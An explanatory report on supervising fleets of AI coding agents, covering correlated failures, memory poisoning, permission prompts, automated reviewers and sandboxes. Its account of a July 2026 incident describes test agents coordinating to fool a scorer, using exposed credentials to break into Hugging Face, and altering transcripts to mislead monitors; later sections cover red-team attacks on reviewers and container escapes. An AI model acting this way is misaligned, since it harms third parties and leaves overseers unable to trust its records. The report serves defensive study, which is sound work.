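Real fleets are somewhere in between, and even a weak link between sessions matters. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two sessions, the variance of the total is:

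np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about one failure. With ρ = 0.01, a correlation too small to notice by comparing two sessions, it is about 3.3 failures, because each session's outcome is correlated with those of 999 others.

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If all the risk came from shared faults, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 days. If failures were independent, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting through even one week without a failure.

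Simultaneous failures can also do more damage than the same number spread over a year. If one agent deletes a table, the developer can restore it from a backup while the other agents keep working, but forty agents that share a key and fail on the same night may delete the backups too.

Dostal had two failures of this kind, though neither did lasting damage. In one cycle, all 46 sessions that his director script launched died within 20 seconds. He blames a usage limit in one place and a login failure in another, but in either case all the sessions relied on the same account. The script counted each crash as a failed attempt at the ticket and dropped a ticket after three failures, so by morning it had wrongly dropped dozens. In the other case, the script didn't specify a model, and more than 747 sessions ran on the most expensive one before he noticed. A script that launches every agent with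 its sandbox off would repeat that mistake in every session too.

### How trouble spreads from one agent to another

Suppose the developer with the failing login tests has five agents running, and one of them finds that the test database password is outdated and uses the production password instead. It writes in the shared notes that the old password is out of date and this one works. The note is accurate, and the other four agents now connect to the production database too. Jiang and colleagues point out that shared state can contaminate other users in this way without an adversary.

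Confident mistakes spread through notes as easily as true statements do. One of Dostal's agents, running on a small model, told him a login bug came from a missing entry in an outside service's settings. He spent 20 minutes checking and found the settings were correct. The cause was three bugs in the code, which the agent had missed. Dostal could check the claim because the agent reported it to him. If it had gone into the shared store, later agents might have acted on it, and a program that consolidates the store every six hours could have merged it with more reliable notes.

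One way to slow this down is to require several agents to confirm a note before others can rely on it. Jiang and colleagues tried this with groups of up to 90 agents that built a shared knowledge base with no human involved. None of the injected texts they tested directly collected enough confirmations to be trusted. A new agent with access to the finished knowledge base did significantly better on unseen customer-service tasks for a telecom company than one without it. They also prove that the risk of accepting a poisoned note falls as the group grows, under assumptions about, among other things, how accurate the reviewers are and how many identities the attacker controls. Those assumptions need checking in a coding fleet. If the agents run the same model, their confirmations aren't independent, because a text that fools one agent may well fool the rest.

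Problems can also spread between agents without a memory store, because one agent's output often becomes another's input. For example, a research subagent may read a web page containing an injected instruction and copy the instruction into its report. The parent agent never opened the page, but it now has the stranger's text in its context window, presented as the subagent's findings. A direct message from another agent creates the same difficulty, because the text of a request alone doesn't prove that anyone authorized the sender to make it.

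A subagent usually starts with all of its parent's authority, because it runs under the same account and can reach the same tokens. A research subagent that only needs to read documentation can open the production key as easily as its parent can. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a well-formed system as one in which authority shrinks at each hand-off. They warn that subagents can bring in hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, so authority can drift as work passes down the chain.

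### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed record of behaviour spreading between agents comes from an accident between 11 and 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

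OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and was supposed to be cut off from the others. But they all installed software packages from the same internal store, which didn't isolate its users from one another, and agents found they could leave text there for others to read.

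Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

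Most of the joint work went into fooling the program that scored the test. The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't reached legitimately. OpenAI had never added that check, so the answers would have passed. According to METR, the agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

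On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public, and posted them to the board. The next morning it got a Hugging Face server to return private data. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, and the total reached about 700. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

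They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

No more than about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the board, but those already using it joined the attack almost automatically. Hundreds of agents ended up acting on one agent's unlikely discovery, so multiplying a single agent's risk by the size of the fleet would have been a poor way to predict what happened.

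### What coordination and access made possible

Coordination let every agent on the board use a credential that one of them had found. It also led to experiments that a lone agent had no reason to try. Some agents ruined their own chances of finishing a task to test an idea for the others, and "recruiters" pressed agents with little working budget left to volunteer. One coordinating agent sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator.

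METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the group didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR can't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The agents could post messages with only the permissions for installing packages. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the package store, and in late June agents used it to obtain administrator rights there. After the store failed under the load on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped issuing the shared one to new workloads. A new message board was running on the rebuilt store by 8 July.

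Agents that had no part in the original attack also gained access through the store. On 19 July, agents in a new OpenAI test, running a different internal model, found key material that agents from the earlier test had left there and used it to become administrators again.

### What differs in a developer's fleet

A developer's fleet is much less likely to do this. These agents were taking a hacking test with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. Some were also allowed to do far more reasoning than OpenAI's products permit, and agents with higher limits were more likely to end up on the board.

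In later tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions can cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each replayed session. Both results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the damage, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

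Other features of the incident could easily turn up in an ordinary fleet. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, though without its cyber safeguards. The first message board predates the hacking test. In May, during a training task unrelated to security, an agent couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Developers often give agents tasks with missing files. Their agents may be able to message one another by design, and often hold working credentials from the start, so they wouldn't have to search the internet for any.

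### How many agents one person can follow

Good measurements of how many agents one person can supervise are hard to find, so the figures here come from practitioners. Osmani advises teams of three to five agents, and Willison can review only one significant change at a time. Dostal's fleet processes 20 to 40 tickets a night. At only ten minutes each, reviewing them would take him three to seven hours, without accounting for any loss of attention from answering one prompt after another.

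He can't rely on the fleet to report its own problems either. One morning he found 124 open pull requests on a single repository. About 90 were duplicates, because the director never checked whether it had already handled a ticket. He later discovered agents that had finished their work but never exited, and were still using memory and blocking new sessions. All five of his mechanisms for detecting such processes had missed them. Each covered one variant of the problem, and together they gave him false confidence.

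OpenAI has far more staff but still misjudged the signs. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, but it resumed the cyber tests two days later. The incident response leads hadn't understood why the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

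When thousands of agents are running, people have to use other models to read the records. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of model access to analyse them. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit a change with an innocent-sounding description.

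The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but couldn't rule it out. A supervisor that runs on the same model as the fleet may share the fleet's blind spots, so their errors aren't independent.

### What a log has to record

Suppose one of the five agents on the laptop empties the production users table. The database's log shows a valid login with the production password, which all five agents can use. The log can't show which agent sent the command unless each has its own account, and it doesn't record why the agent sent it.

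Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it, and to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow both and keep the agent within what the authoriser delegated. For each action, their scheme covers the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation and its target, the permissions passed down, the time and session, and the origin of the content that prompted it. The table applies this scheme to the deletion of the users table and adds rows for the credential and the approval.

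| What to record | What the developer can then find out |
|---|---|
| Exact time of each action | Whether the deletion came before or after another agent changed the shared notes |
| Session, parent session and the person who started it | Which agent sent the command, and for whom |
| Task and permissions passed down | Whether the job included this database |
| Exact command, target and result | What the agent deleted, and what to restore |
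| Source of the text that prompted the action | Whether a note, a web page or another agent suggested it |
| Name of the credential, never its value | Which key to replace |
| Rule, reviewer or person that allowed the action | Which safeguard to correct |

The transcripts METR received had gaps in several of these places. They included approximate start and end times for each session but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resetting a container erased its recent history.

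Agents had also altered some of the records. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case it found was an obvious small test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs from the transcripts it gave METR. Either way, a harness should send its log to a place where the agents can't write, and a developer should compare that log with the records of the services the agents used.

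### Stopping a fleet and revoking its access

Closing the terminal windows may be enough to stop five agents on a laptop, but a fleet with a director script will start new ones. While Dostal was closing his duplicate pull requests, the director on his other machine opened seven more. So the first step is to stop whatever launches the agents, and the second is to stop the running sessions and any subagents or background processes they have started.

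The next step is to revoke the agents' credentials at the services that issued them, because a copied token can keep working after the agent has stopped. If all the agents use the developer's own GitHub token, revoking it stops every agent's access to GitHub, including those working correctly, and may lock the developer out of the tools that use it. If the developer hesitates for that reason, the faulty agent keeps its access for longer. Revoking the login for the model doesn't help, since it leaves the GitHub token valid.

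Agents may also have made or found credentials that nobody issued to them. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories in the package store that the agents had used for messages. Earlier in the month, agents had obtained year-long access tokens for the store. Hugging Face had to replace its own stolen credentials because OpenAI couldn't revoke another company's keys. After an incident, the owner of a fleet therefore has to search for new accounts, tokens and scheduled jobs, and clear the shared notes and stores before restarting any agents.

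OpenAI needed days to shut down the family of research models behind the attack, even with full control of its systems. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running those models. On 29 July they found one more version still running.

OpenAI is building tools that can stop all work of a certain type, or by a certain kind of agent, in one step. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have made a difference on 27 June, when the responders correctly identified the behaviour but let it continue. A small fleet can use a simpler safeguard. Dostal's director now pauses itself if more than 80% of the sessions in a cycle fail almost immediately.

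### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend gradual deployment, strict privilege controls, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

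The guidance came out ten weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its conclusion fits that incident well. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the guidance as warning that excessive privileges, emergent behaviour, dependencies between systems and gaps in accountability can combine in unpredictable ways. These risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as agents gain authority.

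Further Australian advice deals more directly with supervision. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs of both actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for Australian government departments calls for kill switches, a way to return to the last known safe state, and secure decommissioning, including securing the tools, logs and data that an agent leaves behind. OpenAI's package store shows why it matters to secure what agents leave behind.

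Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, planned sets of security controls for different uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

The login example falls well short of the joint guidance, because all five agents can reach the production keys. The task is low-risk, so the developer could meet much of the advice by taking those keys off the laptop. Removing them wouldn't be enough for a fleet that maintains the live service. Under a strict reading of "low-risk and non-sensitive", the organisation shouldn't give agents that job at all.

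## Approval by a person and approval by a second model

The developer in the login example had switched off most permission prompts because they kept interrupting the work. Current harnesses offer several settings between answering every prompt and having none, including an automated reviewer that decides in the developer's place.

### Four ways to decide whether an action runs

| Way of deciding | Claude Code | Codex |
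|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual mode asks before file writes and shell commands | The "untrusted" policy asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Allow by rule | Commands that match a saved rule run without a prompt | Commands in the trusted set run without a prompt |
| Automated review | In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks the action | A reviewing agent answers requests to go beyond the sandbox |
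| Skip all checks | Bypass mode runs nearly everything | Full access removes both the sandbox and the prompts |

According to OpenAI, Codex has separate settings for when the agent asks for approval and who answers, and by default the user answers. In Claude Code, the mode sets the baseline, and the user can modify it with rules that allow a command, forbid it or always ask about it. Anthropic's documentation says that rules forbidding a command hold even in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that in auto mode the harness applies "deny" and "ask" rules before it consults the reviewer. A developer can therefore leave the login tests to the reviewer and still get a prompt before any command deploys the live service.

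When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By mid-November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a script still begin in Manual mode. Since September, a script can have Claude Code automatically refuse any action that would otherwise prompt for approval, so an overnight fleet doesn't have to wait for an answer or run without checks.

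### Why "allow any Python command" allows everything

An allow rule matches the text of a command. Suppose the developer allows every command that starts with "python" because the agent keeps asking to run small scripts. Python is an interpreter, so it runs whatever program it receives. That program can read .env, delete a folder, send a file over the network or start any other command on the machine, and the rule still matches because the command starts with "python".

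Rules for other interpreters, such as Node and Ruby, have the same effect. So does a rule for a package manager's "run" command, which runs whatever commands the project's settings define. Even a rule for the test command allows more than it seems to, because the agent can edit the tests before running them.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Auto mode suspends such broad rules so that the commands go to the reviewer, and restores the rules when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

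Rules that forbid things have the opposite weakness, because many sensible prohibitions can't be expressed as a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, a 2026 study of the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, gives the example "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's contents and not on its name. The study used an automated classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, but that figure is too high, because human annotators confirmed only about a third of the classifier's matches. On the laptop, a rule can stop the file-reading tool from opening .env, but no pattern can express "don't use a production password for a test".

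### How people answer the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* put the figure at roughly 93% and reported that approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% too. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which the agent can present for approval before it starts work, and which users reject 39% of the time. That suggests people do read plans, though they may reject one because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous. A plan also describes the job once, in ordinary language, while a permission prompt shows one command out of perhaps hundreds.

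Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a choice that can leave a secret in the settings file. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Combining automatic approval with interruptions is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but someone has to be watching, so it doesn't work for 35 sessions that run while their owner sleeps.

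### How the automated reviewer decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness lets the agent read and search files without review, since this changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can inspect and undo them with git. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new subagents and changes elsewhere on the disk go to the reviewer.

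The reviewer is instructed to lean towards blocking, and it first answers only yes or no. It runs again only if it would block the action, and then it reasons through the case before deciding. If it still blocks the action, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if it is unattended.

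The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted text. Anthropic accepts that this keeps the reviewer from checking some details. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the number in a search or guessed it.

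Judging actions by the user's request also fails when someone has deceived the user. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent out cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Under auto mode's current rules, the reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request.

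Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. It judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox and, according to OpenAI, doesn't run for routine actions inside it. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it uses a separate agent because the main one is trying to finish the task and so may treat a boundary as just another obstacle.

In the login example, auto mode would let the agent open .env with its file-reading tool, so the production password would still end up in the context window. The reviewer could block the agent when it tried to run a command that used the password. Anthropic's list of actions the reviewer should block includes a similar case, in which an agent meets a login error and starts searching for other credentials. But the forged signing key that Bouras and colleagues planted needs only an edit to a source file in the project, and such edits skip review. In Manual mode, the developer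 would at least see that edit before it happened.

### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The reviewer then judged the same commands.

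People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked six, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

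Requiring approval from both a person and the reviewer would block 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. People caught nearly 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed may have looked less alarming to people too.

The order of the checks also matters. A harness could ask a person only about commands the reviewer had blocked, and let the person overrule it. The testers approved 800 of those 937 commands, so if they answered the same way, most of the protection would disappear. A rare question with a reason attached might get more attention than a routine prompt, but the study didn't test this.

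People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, so some of the fall may come from testers who clicked quickly and were therefore more likely to reach 50 prompts. If the fall is real, someone running six agents would start missing more dangerous commands much sooner, because they would get through 50 prompts faster.

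Anthropic was also testing its own product in this study and hasn't published the commands. The testers weren't risking their own code or customers, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The study also doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked safe commands, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, to match the reviewer, developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for people who approve 97% of what they see, but the true gap could be much smaller than the published one.

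### Harm in real sessions, and Apollo's attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

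This evidence is closer to ordinary work than the tester study, but it is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, habits or models. The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for all sessions. If the safety systems flagged some auto mode sessions because the agent attempted something that the reviewer then blocked, those harmless sessions would make the auto mode rate look lower. The difference is consistent with the reviewer preventing harm, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the reviewer. Anthropic's claim that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests has the same self-selection problem.

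Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to find attacks that the reviewer would miss. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, other safety threats and a broad range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public or has unsaved changes.

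Apollo then ran a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the separate set are more convincing because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to it. The published results don't show whether the stricter reviewer also blocks more harmless actions, and because the attacks were designed to succeed, these miss rates don't apply to ordinary work.

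### False alarms and independent tests

Two academic groups have tested auto mode's design. Their results are much less favourable than those Anthropic published in March, though they chose harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when a colleague's job has a similar name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The table compares the error rates from all three sources.

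| Test | Dangerous cases that got through | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions by its own employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that the reviewer saw | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 62.7% of 102 | 3.9% of 102 |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history.

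A false alarm rate of 0.4% means the reviewer blocks one in every 250 safe actions. This causes little trouble when the agent can try another way. But if one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the reviewer missed 17% of those, it would block about five safe actions for every dangerous one it caught. A person who had to check its blocks would mostly see false alarms and might soon approve the blocked actions by habit too.

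Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The reviewer doesn't see the results of the agent's searches, so it often can't tell who owns a job. Another 93 of the agent's 253 changes were file edits that skipped review, and including them raised the miss rate to 81.0%. This part of the test is somewhat artificial, because the test environment kept its list of jobs in a project file, so editing the file counted as cancelling a job. Real clusters don't usually work like that, but some teams control their servers through files in a repository. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with checks bypassed. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and dates from April, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks.

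A more recent test by Wu and colleagues, from October, used a different company's model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, inside Claude Code and with Anthropic's rules. It therefore tests auto mode's design more than the product people use. Of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. The run without approval used a different harness, so this modest difference is uncertain.

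Their explanation also applies to human reviewers. The same cleanup command can delete temporary build files in one project and all the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what it does. Anyone who sees only the command's text can't tell the two apart. When Wu and colleagues had a stricter reviewer read the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

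Caper, a proposed review system, first runs the command in a copy of the workspace without network access. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any credentials and whether it tried to connect anywhere. A reviewing model compares this report with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace and gives the agent the reason. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, the share of hidden-harm tasks that resulted in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false alarms fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

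Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and neither of their benchmarks included an attacker who knew how it worked. A harmful tool could run harmlessly during the trial run and do damage later. The trial run also has to be cut off from the outside world, because restoring files can't undo the leak of a password. But the comparison supports their main point, since the agent, the reviewing model and the rest of the harness stayed the same and only the evidence changed.

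### Whether the reviewer should be the default

Johann Rehberger reported that his August attack on auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs in small samples. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort reviewer, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system and limits on network access. Rehberger finds this reply hard to reconcile with the 0% attack rate from the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic had publicised. Crosley thinks that both can be true but that Anthropic shouldn't have marketed the 0% as a property of the product.

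The argument for the default is that, in practice, the alternative is a tired person clicking "yes". Willison wrote that he "absolutely" accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Crosley would also leave it on, because turning it off would bring back the prompts that people approve by reflex.

Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study still got through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and described the feature as meant mainly for people who were skipping the checks.

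The new default mostly affects users who never chose a starting mode, and they were the ones still getting prompts. Users who deliberately chose a mode keep it, though some see a one-time offer to switch, so developers in bypass mode don't move automatically. For most of the users who do move, the change is probably an improvement, given how the testers performed and how many users had allowed any Python command. But the minority who read each prompt lose a check on file edits that the reviewer doesn't replace, unless they switch back to Manual mode.

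Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An "ask" rule for only the few commands that deploy or delete something would keep approval prompts rare enough for people to read each one. This works only if the agent can't do the same thing through a command the rule doesn't match.

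## Limiting what an agent can touch on the machine and the network

An approval rule matches the text of a command, but a sandbox limits what the command can do once it runs. If a developer allows every Python command but the sandbox lets Python write only to the project folder, a script that tries to delete a different folder will fail, however the agent wrote it.

### From restricted processes to separate machines

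Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine's own kernel the agent's commands can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process. On macOS, the harness starts a command under Seatbelt, a built-in framework, with a profile that defines what the command may do. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts the command with its own view of the machine, in which most folders can be read-only and network access can be removed. Anything the command launches has the same limits.

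A container gives the process its own file system, and the user chooses which folders to connect to it. However, the machine's kernel still handles every request the process makes. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of those requests. A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel, and a program called the hypervisor separates it from the real machine.

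| Kind | What it blocks | Cost in convenience | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | Files and connections outside the rules | Starts at once, but some tools fail | A gap in the rules, or a flaw in the machine's kernel |
| Container | Everything the user hasn't connected | The user has to set up tools and logins inside it | A careless setting, or a flaw in the container software or the kernel |
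| gVisor | The same, plus most direct contact with the machine's kernel | Some software runs slowly or not at all | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the limits around it |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate kernel | Slower to start, uses more memory, and needs a way to share files | A flaw in the hypervisor or in a channel to the real machine |

This ranking is approximate. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than small VMs but says Seatbelt is harder to rank because the kernel enforces Seatbelt's rules. A strict Seatbelt profile could well protect more than a container with the whole home folder mounted.

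Some test suites start their own containers, and developers often allow this by giving the agent's container access to Docker's control channel. Alderson points out in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that this effectively gives the agent control of the whole machine. He recommends throwaway VMs, which he says can start from a saved snapshot in seconds. OpenAI rejected a throwaway VM for Codex on Windows because the agent has to work with the user's real files and tools, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

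Inconvenience may be one reason many people use no sandbox. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of coding-agent users ran their agents in one. The survey covered only 68 such users, whom he recruited from his own network, a startup community and his university, and he calls the results anecdotal. He also built the VM sandbox that the survey was meant to inform.

### Whether models can break out of a container

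*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the best independent measurement of whether models can escape containers. The researchers set 18 tasks in which a model had to get out of a container and read a file on the host machine. They planted a known weakness in each setup. The host was itself a VM, so a successful escape did no harm.

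In the original tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half their attempts. They did well on the easy tasks, which mostly involved careless settings like those in real developer tools, but never solved the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, later solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its token budget was 40 times as large, which may explain part of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the model ran a destructive exploit.

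The researchers told the models to escape and made sure there was a way out, so these results don't measure how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained container. But developers do misconfigure containers and miss updates, and the models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on plain Docker. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. The researchers didn't test escapes from a hypervisor, so their results don't show how much stronger a VM is than a container.

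### How a list of permitted addresses works

A list of permitted addresses is useful only if commands can't bypass it. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy checks the name of the requested address against the list. If the address is new, the harness normally asks the developer, or the automated reviewer in auto mode.

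OpenAI's first Windows prototype could not reliably block network access. According to Wiesen, it used settings that sent network tools' traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's outgoing traffic. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

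Strict limits also break legitimate tools. Most database drivers can't use Claude Code's proxy, so a login test that connects to a remote test database fails inside the sandbox even if the developer has permitted the database's address. Anthropic suggests running the test command outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. If the command is a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script before running it, so Anthropic recommends asking for approval before each run.

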